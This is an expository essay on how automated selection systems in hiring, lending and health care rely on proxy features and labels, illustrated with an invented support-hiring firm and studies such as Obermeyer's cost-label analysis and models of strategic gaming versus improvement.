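# Proxy measures in automated selection and how the people assessed respond

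## What an automated selection system measures

Automated selection is the use of software to score, rank or filter people who apply for something in short supply, such as a job, a loan or a university place. The software uses what the organisation has on file about each applicant, such as a résumé, a test result or a payment history, to produce a number or a yes-or-no decision. The organisation most wants to know how well the person will do the job, or whether they will repay, but that information is not on file. The software therefore scores facts that have usually accompanied good performance or repayment, and applicants who know or guess which facts those are can change what they show.

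Automated selection is common in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. That figure comes from a 2021 survey by Fuller, Raman and colleagues in *Hidden Workers*, a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, and it covers recruiting software in general, not only software that screens or ranks applicants. According to the extract in Job Market Monitor's *Hidden Workers* (2022), 94% of the employers surveyed used such software for an initial filter or ranking of candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. The filter can be very simple and need not involve machine learning. Most systems use a college degree or a precisely worded skill as a proxy for other attributes, according to a passage from the same report quoted in ITPro's *Automated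 hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates*.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has studied fewer firms in more detail. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on over 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, so it gives no share for the economy as a whole. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers mostly scored people early, before any human contact, and did so for jobs with many applicants or for graduates with little on their CVs. In one example, a company gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment.

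### From application to shortlist

Brackwater, an invented firm that sells accounting software to small businesses, has a thousand applicants for ten technical support jobs. It wants people who can find and fix problems with customers' software. That ability is the trait, the property of a person that the selection is meant to find but that nobody can observe directly. The firm's aim is what it wants from the selection as a whole, in this case good support work over several years. A gifted troubleshooter who resigns after four months has the trait but doesn't serve the aim.

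To choose among a thousand people, Brackwater relies on proxies, which are observable things that stand in for a trait or an aim. It uses proxies for both the software's inputs and the outcome to be predicted. The inputs, called features, are facts about each applicant. Brackwater has three: the mark out of ten on a short online troubleshooting test, the number of years in earlier support jobs (counted up to five), and whether the résumé names a ticketing program, which is software that support teams use to log customers' requests. The outcome, called the label, is the recorded result that the software learns to predict. Brackwater's label is the number of requests, or tickets, that each past recruit closed per week in the first six months. It has those counts for 300 people, all of whom it hired.

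The scoring rule is the function that turns features into a score. Brackwater's software goes through the 300 records, finds the weights that best match the ticket counts and, after rescaling to a maximum of 100, arrives at this:

score = 5 × test mark + 4 × years of support work + 30 if the résumé names a ticketing program

The firm interviews the fifty highest-scoring applicants, which this year means everyone with 80 points or more. An applicant who scores nine on the test and has five years' experience, but didn't think to name the program, gets 45 + 20 = 65 points and no interview. Another who scores seven and has four years' experience, but did name the program, gets 35 + 16 + 30 = 81 points and is interviewed.

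Suppose the applicant with 65 points reads online that recruiters' software looks for ticketing programs, adds a line about one to the résumé and applies again, now scoring 95. This is a strategic response, meaning any change people make to their features because they expect a score to depend on them. In this case the line was true and improved the ranking, but an applicant who had never opened a ticketing program could have added the same line.

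Whether the arrangement works depends on the score's validity, the degree to which it measures what its users intend. If Brackwater's score is valid, applicants who are better at solving customers' problems mostly get higher scores.

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants with 12 or 16 short online games intended to bring out traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The features are details of how a person plays. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database, so the label is in effect resemblance to people already in the job. The model gives each applicant a probability between 0 and 1, and the study treats anyone above 0.5 as recommended. On average, 58.2% of a position's applicants were recommended,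 and the rest were unlikely to get further consideration from a hiring manager. Bommasani and colleagues had the scores for some 4 million applications to 156 employers, but no outside measure of how good the applicants were or how valid the models were, so they could not tell whether high scorers would have done the job better.

### Why proxies are unavoidable and how they fail

Brackwater would still be relying on a proxy even if it put every applicant on the support desk for a week. It would learn more than it does from a résumé, but it would be inferring ability from one week's behaviour on that week's tickets. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe features as a layer between a person's real properties and the decision. The properties shape the features, and the evaluator sees only the features. Their main example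 is a school test, where the mark stands in for what the pupil has learned. Brackwater's aim, years of good work, is even harder to observe than ability, because that work has not happened yet when the firm has to choose.

If the new recruits disappoint, there are three quite different faults that could explain it, and they need different repairs.

The feature may be a noisy sign of the trait. Suppose 500 of the thousand applicants are able, and 350 of them name a ticketing program, as do 150 of the other 500. Then 70% of the applicants who name one are able, compared with the 50% Brackwater would get by drawing lots. But the system still gives 30 points to 150 applicants who are not able and withholds them from 150 who are. These errors occur without any attempt to deceive, because some able people write short résumés and some weak ones once worked near a support team. More evidence, such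 as a longer test or a reference, usually reduces them.

Noise can affect some people more than others, though, and then more of the same evidence may not help. One of the pymetrics games measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, relayed a friend's objection that risk aversion looks very different in someone at the poverty line. A player may be careful by temperament or from having been poor, and a longer game would probably not separate the two.

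A label that differs from the aim harms selection even when the features are excellent. Brackwater's label is the number of tickets closed. A recruit who sends every customer a stock reply and closes the ticket will have a high count, and a higher one when customers write back and open second tickets. A colleague who spends an hour finding the cause of a problem closes fewer. Software trained on these counts will give high scores to applicants who resemble the first recruit, and will do so more reliably the more records it has. Checking the scores against past data won't reveal the problem, because they predict the label well. A longer test that predicted ticket counts better would make the shortlist worse, so Brackwater has to change what it counts.

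Applicants' responses cause trouble once the rule is in use. When Brackwater was gathering its 300 records, people named a ticketing program because they had worked with one. Once applicants learn that the line is worth 30 points, people include it because they want an interview. Suppose 450 of the able applicants and 400 of the others now include it. About 53% of the 850 people with the line are then able (450 ÷ 850), which is hardly better than drawing lots. The rule would still do well when checked against the old records, which are accurate but describe people who were not writing for the software. The firm could not detect the change from this year's applications alone, because they would look the same if the line had always been this weak a sign of ability.

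Keeping a selection rule secret offers limited protection. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people tend to learn about a rule from its decisions, and that until they do, insiders who know how the system works have an advantage.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who write about this last problem usually cite one of two sayings from the 1970s, often treating them as the same. Goodhart's law, as Goodhart (2006) words it, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased it in the more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

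Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and the regularity he had in mind was one he had estimated himself. In *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he recalls the law as a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. In 1970, the Bank had asked him to estimate how much money people and firms in the UK would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and he found that the relation was quite stable in past data. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money.

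Within a couple of years the relation broke down for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred. Goodhart argues that the banks, now free to compete, raised deposit rates so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Critics blamed loose policy instead. The relation for a narrower measure of money stayed stable, and Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator. This pattern is suggestive but hardly settles the argument with the critics. The case also differs from the ones people now use Goodhart's law to describe, because the banks were seeking market share rather than trying to look good on a measure.

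Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of public programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. In another, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff conducted quick, ineffective interviews. Brackwater's ticket count is a later version of the same measure. Campbell described the evidence as mostly anecdotal and allowed that some indicators, such as the census, seemed fairly immune.

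Goodhart's law concerns a predictive relation that stops holding, as in the fall from 70% to 53% at Brackwater. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured. It would apply to a training course for support staff that cut its hours on fault-finding to make room for résumé wording. Campbell also describes corruption that increases the more a measure is used, whereas Goodhart describes a relation that tends to collapse once an authority relies on it.

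Neither law helps much in predicting what will happen at a particular firm, because neither specifies who responds, how hard it is to respond or whether the response does any harm. The figure of 53% depended on large numbers of weak applicants adding the line. If 480 of the able applicants had added it and only 160 of the others, 75% of the people with the line would be able, and the feature would have become more informative as applicants responded to it. The difficulty of responding matters because Brackwater's three features are not equally easy to change. A line on a résumé takes a minute to add, a better test mark may take weeks of study, and nobody can quickly gain five years of experience, though they can claim to have it.

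Responding to a score is not always harmful. An applicant who studies troubleshooting to pass the test is responding to the score just as much as one who memorises leaked answers, but Brackwater would welcome the studying. Some responses harm the person who makes them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare risk score whose features include a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that families may avoid help they need for fear of a high score.

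## When the predicted outcome is not what the organisation wants

Brackwater's ticket count would mislead the firm even if no applicant knew about its scoring rule, because closing tickets is not the same as solving customers' problems. Managers had this trouble with pay and promotion long before software, and the management scholar Steven Kerr described it in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. His examples include a university that hopes its professors will teach well but promotes them for what they publish, and an insurance company that tried to track accuracy in paying claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when a company pays them too little but seldom when it pays too much, so the count missed most overpayments, and staff learned to pay when in doubt. Kerr put much of the blame on managers' preference for measures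 that look objective and behaviour that is easy to see.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that the folly is often sensible, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once and rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a way to do so. This defence seems to depend on people knowing what the organisation hopes for. A professor who wins promotion by publishing still knows that the university wants good teaching, and may provide it. Software that learns from a label has no such knowledge, so anything the label omits will be reflected in the score only by accident, unless somebody accounts for it later in the process.

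### What hiring labels record

The most convenient label is the firm's own past hiring decisions. Records of these decisions are plentiful and include rejected applicants, whereas a firm can record job performance only for people it hired. But the records contain no information about how well anyone did the job, and the decisions reflect the habits of whoever made them.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company started the project in 2014, using ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, and gave it up by early 2017. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the tool penalised applications from women's colleges. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The episode is better evidence of how this fault arises than of how common it is now. Coston pairs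 it with an admissions algorithm at St George's, a medical school, which learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and applicants from racial minorities. The vendor pymetrics, whose models measure resemblance to a client's current employees, uses a closely related label, since the client chose those employees and they stayed.

Interview passes are a narrower record of the same kind. They leave out everything that happens after the interview, and they also reflect the interviewer's tastes and the applicant's skill at being interviewed. If the software accurately predicts whom interviewers will like, they will mostly meet people they like, and the interview will seldom catch what the software missed.

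Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, note that commercial employers frequently use managers' reviews as a proxy for future job performance. A supervisor's rating comes from someone who has watched the recruit work, but it leaves out work the supervisor doesn't see and adds the supervisor's opinion of the person. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, imagine a company that predicts performance reviews from résumés, then checks the predictions with standard fairness metrics on records held back from training. If reviewers mark some groups down unfairly, the model can still pass, because the held-back records contain the same unfair reviews. Fawkes and colleagues found label problems of this kind in 69% of the benchmark datasets they examined for testing fairness methods. The datasets cover lending, criminal justice, employment and admissions,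 among other fields.

Retention, or how long a recruit stays, depends less on a supervisor's opinion, and in some jobs it is close to what the employer wants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms with low-skilled service jobs. The median recruit stayed 99 days and one in six left after only a month, although the firms spent the first several weeks on paid training, so these employers had good reason to care about retention. But retention doesn't measure how well anyone works, and it depends partly on the recruit's other options. A weak recruit with no other offers may stay for years while a competitor hires the strong one away. Managers also affect retention, since being lenient with certain recruits will lengthen their stay.

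### Health costs as a label for health needs

The fullest evidence on a badly chosen label comes from health care, where researchers could see the features, the label, the scores and the patients' later health. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems rely on commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

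*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care there between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose score was above the 97th percentile, and asked patients' doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

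Across the range of scores, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, the outcome the tool predicted. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

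Both findings can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, patients' trust in doctors, and how doctors treat patients. When a group gets less care for the same illness, software that predicts cost will rank people in that group as healthier than they are, and improving its cost predictions will make it reproduce this error more closely.

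To judge the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a tool without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is hypothetical, although people often quote it as the result of fixing the tool. None of the labels that the researchers tried produced a share close to it.

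In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues examined how changing the label could affect selection in practice. They trained three predictors on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. All three excluded race and differed only in the label. The table shows who was at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Label | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
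|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The group also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital might mind the lower share of spending if saving money is part of its aim. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index combining health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

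The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor receive few diagnoses, so the count probably still understates illness among those with poor access to care. The programme is meant for the patients whom extra nursing would help most, and they aren't necessarily the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues don't treat cost as an absurd choice. Sicker patients cost more on average, the programme was partly meant to save money, and an industry-wide evaluation of ten such tools had measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Ordinary checks can miss a wrong label like this one, which looked good on average but failed for a particular group.

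### How much of the gain reaches the aim

Suppose Brackwater stops using ticket counts and trains its software on supervisors' six-month ratings instead. The new score correlates at 0.6 with the rating, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The rating correlates at 0.5 with the aim, which is several years of good support work. Both figures would be respectable in practice, though the firm couldn't calculate the second without waiting years and finding a better way to judge the work.

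With all three quantities expressed in standard deviations from the average applicant, the relations are:

score = 0.6 × rating + e

aim = 0.5 × rating + u

Here e is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with the rating, and u is the part of the aim that is uncorrelated with the rating. If e and u are also uncorrelated with each other, the score is related to the aim only through the rating, and the correlation between score and aim is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

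If the three quantities are jointly normal (the bell curve extended to several variables), the applicants with the top 10% of scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean score. Hiring them gains Brackwater 0.6 × 1.755, or about 1.05 standard deviations, on the rating, and 0.30 × 1.755, or about 0.53, on the aim. A vendor can truthfully demonstrate the first figure from past records, even though the firm's gain on what it wants is only half as large.

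Even a score that predicted every rating perfectly would gain 1.755 on the rating but only 0.88 on the aim. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment, the Oracle Test, taken from earlier work by Chouldechova and others on child welfare screening. A developer imagines a model that predicts the label without error and asks what would still be wrong. Any remaining problem is with the label, so more data or a better algorithm will not fix it.

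The figure of 0.30 depends on e and u being unrelated, which is a strong assumption. If r is the correlation between them, the score's correlation with the aim becomes

0.30 + r × √(1 − 0.6²) × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.30 + 0.69r.

A positive r benefits the organisation because it means that, among recruits with equal ratings, those with higher test scores do better work. This can happen when the troubleshooting test picks up careful fault-finding that supervisors fail to notice. If r is 0.2, the test's correlation with the aim is 0.44 and the gain from hiring the top tenth is about 0.77.

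A negative r arises when the score and the rating share an error. Suppose supervisors overrate confident people and the software has found features that go with confidence. If two recruits have the same rating, the one with the higher score probably earned it more through confidence and less through good work. With r at −0.2, the score's correlation with job performance drops to 0.16 and the gain to 0.28. If r is below about −0.43, that correlation turns negative, and the top tenth would be worse at the job than applicants chosen at random. The score's correlation with the rating is 0.6 in all these cases, so Brackwater can't tell from scores and ratings alone which case applies.

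### The causes behind a proxy label

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show where such errors come from. Y* is the outcome that the decision-makers care about but cannot observe, which in hiring could be either the trait or the aim, and Y is the label that stands in for it. X is the set of features, which influence both the human and the software. Z is information that only the human can use, such as an impression from an interview. D is the decision, whether made by a person, the software or both together.

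The ways a label can mislead depend heavily on whether a further arrow runs from D to the outcomes. There is no such arrow when software estimates the nutritional content of a meal, because the estimate does not change the meal. In that case, only one of the problems that Guerdan and colleagues describe can arise: measurement error, a systematic difference between Y and Y*. Supervisors introduce this kind of error when they overrate confident people.

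Hiring is different, because a job offer affects what happens next. Guerdan and colleagues list four more sources of error for decisions of this kind. Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcomes. If Brackwater's managers gave the recruits they liked best the easiest customers, the ratings partly reflect how easy the customers were. Selective labels mean that the firm has no ratings for people it turned away. Selection bias arises when earlier recruiters favoured some sorts of applicant, so the software has few records of the others and learns little about them. Confounding occurs when something missing from the file, such as an easy manner on the phone, affected both who got the job and how well they did it. These errors can occur together, and correcting one may leave the others in place.

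The framework also separates measurement from prediction, which developers tend to treat as one step. In measurement, developers decide how to estimate Y* from the records they have. In prediction, the software learns to predict that estimate from the features. Developers can test the prediction step on records they kept out of training, but they can't test the measurement step that way because none of the records contains Y*. A developer who simply trains the software to predict a column called "performance rating" has still made a measurement decision, which is to treat Y and Y* as the same.

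Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with predictive software. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the label as the true target, gave the person and the software the same facts, and set a task in which decisions did not affect outcomes. A hiring manager's situation differs in all three ways, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether a manager using a score would choose better than the score alone.

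### Whether managers' discretion closes the gap

A common defence of imperfect labels is that the software can do the rough ranking and managers will correct it where it goes wrong. On this view, managers can do so because they meet the applicants, notice things that are not on file and care about aims that the label leaves out.

Hoffman and colleagues tested this on a large scale. The 15 firms they studied introduced an online questionnaire, location by location, covering technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and job scenarios. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating, based on which answers had correlated with later success at work. Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could hire whom they liked. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them after testing began. Recruits hired after a location adopted the test stayed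 about 25% longer than expected under the firms' earlier practice.

The researchers then looked at managers who went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible given the applicants and vacancies. The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with recruits staying in the job for about 6% less time. This suggests that managers don't overrule the test only when they know something useful, because those who did so more often would then have ended up with better recruits.

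The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The researchers did not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. But the result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. They also compared recruits hired as exceptions with applicants whom the same manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows roughly 12% longer. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4% and statistically uncertain.

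A harder objection is that discretion lets managers pursue aims missing from the label, and a study that judges them by length of stay may penalise them for doing so. A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave early but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the recruits, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got higher output. Their estimate was slightly negative, and they could rule out all but a very small benefit. This is strong evidence against speed as the hidden aim, but it doesn't address accuracy, patience with customers, or anything else not measured by length of stay or output per hour.

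The hospital data provide a second test, with a measure closer to the aim. Doctors could see patients' records when they decided whom to enrol in the care programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random within each band of the score, at that band's actual enrolment rate, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% for the random draw, so the doctors' discretion did not direct places to sicker people either. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and the doctors may have had reasons that the data don't show, but these figures give little sign that they made up for the cost label.

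Discretion may work better in other kinds of jobs. Hoffman and colleagues stress that the jobs they studied involved a single, simple task with no teamwork, and that hiring managers generally did not supervise their recruits afterwards, so they had fewer chances to discover their mistakes. They cite research by Li and Agha, which found that expert reviewers' judgements of scientific proposals contained information missing from CVs and other quantitative measures, and a study by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, which found that managers' discretion over performance management was valuable in a high-skilled service profession. A theoretical follow-up by Alex Frankel identifies conditions under which a firm does best to allow exceptions but cap their number. A cap would let managers act on their strongest information while limiting how far they can indulge a bias.

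Such a rule would not help applicants whom the managers never see. The managers in the 15 firms could choose red applicants, and often did. Brackwater's interviewers meet only fifty people out of a thousand, all picked by score, so even an interviewer who is excellent at judging troubleshooters cannot hire any of the other 950.

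## Gaming, improvement and misrepresentation

The 950 applicants Brackwater does not interview could get an interview only by scoring higher. Improvement is a strategic response that raises the score by raising the trait being measured, such as practising fault-finding for a month before the test. Gaming raises the score without raising the trait, as when an applicant memorises leaked answers or claims five years of support work after doing two.

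Misrepresentation is gaming by stating or implying something false, as with the invented experience. Memorised answers are also misrepresentation if the instructions ask for the applicant's own work, because submitting them then implies that they are the applicant's own.

These definitions compare a person who has responded to the score with how the same person would have been without responding. An applicant who would have taken a fault-finding course anyway has learned something, but not in response to the score. Motive makes no difference, so someone who studies only to get past the filter has improved as much as someone who studies out of interest. A response can be part improvement and part gaming, as when a course teaches some fault-finding and some test technique. On a risk score, where people want a low number, "raising" the score means lowering it.

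*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) traces gaming to the use of proxies. When the US draws lots among diversity visa applicants from the same country, it estimates nothing about them, so they have no estimate to influence. When an organisation does estimate a trait, people can avoid, alter or obfuscate the data it uses. Classifying responses by tactic doesn't show whether the trait itself improved, since an applicant can alter a test mark by studying or by using a crib sheet.

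### Four hard cases

Rewording a truthful résumé to match the job advertisement is gaming under these definitions. The applicant who went from 65 points to 95 by adding a true line about a ticketing program was no better at the job afterwards. But Brackwater may well benefit from the change if the applicant was already good. In a model of people near a pass mark, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*) also find that the firm benefits when someone already qualified manipulates their features and gets in. "Gaming" in this sense therefore doesn't imply blame. In the same model, though, a firm that fails to expect manipulation also admits many unqualified people. The résumé becomes misrepresentation when true words imply something false, for instance when an applicant lists under "experience" a program they once opened on a training day.

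Whether interview coaching is improvement or gaming depends on what the coach teaches and what the job requires. Kleinberg and Raghavan contrast applicants who learn material that will help them at work with applicants who memorise answers they found online. They also quote Daniel Koretz, who divides the ways teachers prepare pupils for tests into seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes testing hope for three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating, and only cheating is plainly dishonest. For Brackwater, an hour spent learning to explain a fault to a customer is improvement, because support staff talk to customers all day. The same hour would be mostly gaming if the applicant were being hired to repair servers away from customers.

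A certificate that teaches little is harder to classify because it involves no false claim. Suppose Brackwater gives 20 points for one because past recruits who held it did well. They did well mostly because the people who sat the exam already knew the material. A new applicant who crams for a weekend gains the same 20 points and a little knowledge. The knowledge is improvement, but it is worth far less than 20 points, and the rest of the gain is gaming. The certificate may still help the firm choose if able people find it easier to earn, even though earning it doesn't make them more able.

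A family that avoids food stamps or public housing because a child welfare score counts their use gets a better score without making its child any safer. This also fits the definition of gaming, although the family lies to nobody and may be worse off without the help. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that such cases don't match the intuitive notion of gaming, and describe the problem as a rule that pushes people to act against their own interests. The definition covers how the score relates to the trait but not who is harmed, and in this case most of the harm falls on the family and the child.

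### When effort converts into gaming at a profit

An organisation that wants improvement has to make it the best use of an applicant's effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan model this with a single applicant who has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the actions, only the features they produce:

feature i = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is the rate at which that action contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is a function that rises with effort but may flatten out. The evaluator announces a rule that turns features into a score, and the applicant divides the effort budget among actions to score as high as possible. The rule must be monotone, meaning that doing better on every feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature on which doing better raises it.

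Suppose Brackwater scores a knowledge test and a work sample, and points rise in proportion to effort. One unit of study adds 1 point to each score. One unit of cheating adds c points to the test score only, and one unit of copying someone else's work adds d points to the sample score only. The table shows what a unit of each kind of effort adds to the total score.

| Gain from gaming | Weights | Study | Cheating | Copying |
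|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = d = 1.5 | half test, half sample | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| c = d = 1.5 | test only | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| c = d = 3 | half test, half sample | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c = d = 3 | test only | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When c and d are 1.5, cheating raises the test mark more than studying does, and copying raises the sample mark more than studying does. Studying is still the best choice if the two marks are weighted equally, because it raises both, but cheating is the best choice if only the test is scored.

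If the test has weight w and the sample 1 − w, study earns 1 point per unit, cheating earns cw and copying earns d(1 − w). Study earns at least as much as cheating when w is no more than 1/c, and at least as much as copying when 1 − w is no more than 1/d. Both conditions can hold only if 1/c + 1/d is at least 1. With c and d at 1.5, the sum is 1.33, and any test weight from one third to two thirds meets both conditions. If the test is very easy to cheat on (c = 4) but the sample is hard to copy (d = 1.2), the sum is 1.08, and Brackwater can still use the test if its weight is between a sixth and a quarter.

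When c and d are both 3, the sum is 0.67, and no weights make studying the applicant's best choice. The applicant can replace one unit of study with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying, and get the same two marks with a third of a unit left over. Splitting the remainder equally between cheating and copying raises both marks to 1.5. The applicant therefore does better by not studying under any monotone rule.

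Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this swap into a general test. They find the least effort, on any mix of actions, that would do at least as well on every feature as one unit of effort on the action the evaluator wants. If this minimum is less than one unit, people can do as well with less effort by choosing a different mix, and no monotone rule can induce the wanted action. If it is exactly one unit, some linear rule can, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. So whenever any monotone rule induces the wanted effort, a linear one does too, and a more elaborate formula, such as a bonus for doing well on both parts, would not help Brackwater here.

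The proof uses duality, a standard result that links the problem of meeting a set of requirements with the least effort to the problem of assigning values to those requirements. When no substitute for a unit of study takes less than a unit of effort, the features can be given values at which no action earns more per unit of effort than study does, and those values serve as the weights. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the right weights depend on the size of the effort budget and on how quickly returns fall, but whether suitable weights exist depends on neither.

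Adding a second feature can also do harm. Suppose Brackwater wants applicants to practise both fault-finding and writing to customers. Each kind of practice adds 3 points per unit of effort to its own test, and a crib sheet adds 2 points to both tests. If the firm scores fault-finding alone, a unit of practice earns 3 points and a unit on the crib sheet earns 2. If it weights the tests equally, a unit of either practice earns 1.5 and the crib sheet earns 2. No monotone rule gets applicants to do both kinds of practice, because they can get the same marks from three quarters of a unit on the crib sheet as from half a unit on each kind of practice. Whether a second test helps or harms depends on whether the wanted effort or the gaming also raises its score. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this pattern to prove that, with many actions, finding the best achievable mix can be computationally intractable.

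Several assumptions limit what an employer can take from the model. It assumes that every applicant has the same exchange rates, calculates perfectly and has no scruples about cheating, and that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features. It also assumes that a higher score always helps the applicant, whereas Brackwater interviews everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work for yes-or-no decisions. Still, when no weights induce study, the condition suggests what else an employer could change. If supervising the test reduced the yield from cheating to less than 1.5 points per unit of effort, some set of weights would induce study, even if copying still yielded 3.

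### Whether designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

In the example, study made applicants better at the job by assumption. A real employer has to find out whether it does, and plausible guesses can be wrong. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) cite a study by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce as evidence that rewarding punctuality does not make employees more productive.

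Their example is a software company that scores applicants on their contributions to open-source projects, programs that anyone may inspect and help write. In the company's records, contributors are better engineers. This could be because contributing builds skill, or because skilled people enjoy contributing. Rewarding contributions produces more of them in either case, but it produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

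Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule induces as the average outcome after everyone has responded, minus the average outcome before. They say that a rule incentivises improvement if this is above zero and gaming if it is not. Since it is an average over everyone, a rule can pass even though many individuals game it. Their argument that designing such a rule requires causal knowledge has four premises:

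1. A response changes the outcome only if the person changes something that causes it.
2. Where one thing causes another, people can make some change to the cause that raises the effect on average.
3. Records of features and outcomes do not, in general, reveal which way causation runs.
4. A general method for designing incentives would take any records, and any costs of changing features, and either return a rule that induces improvement or correctly report that none exists.

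Suppose someone had such a method. They could give it the company's records, with skill as the outcome, and specify that applicants can change only their contributions. If contributing builds skill, the second premise implies that some rule will work, so the method must return one. If skill leads to contributing instead, the first premise implies that no rule can work, so the method must report failure. Either result shows the direction of causation. Repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables would give the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. The method must therefore include a way of discovering causes, which by the third premise cannot rest on the records alone.

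The second premise can fail. Miller and colleagues give a case in which the cause changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, as a training course might if it helped half of the people who took it and set the other half back by the same amount. They prove that the premise holds for a broad class of models in which random influences add to the effects of the causes.

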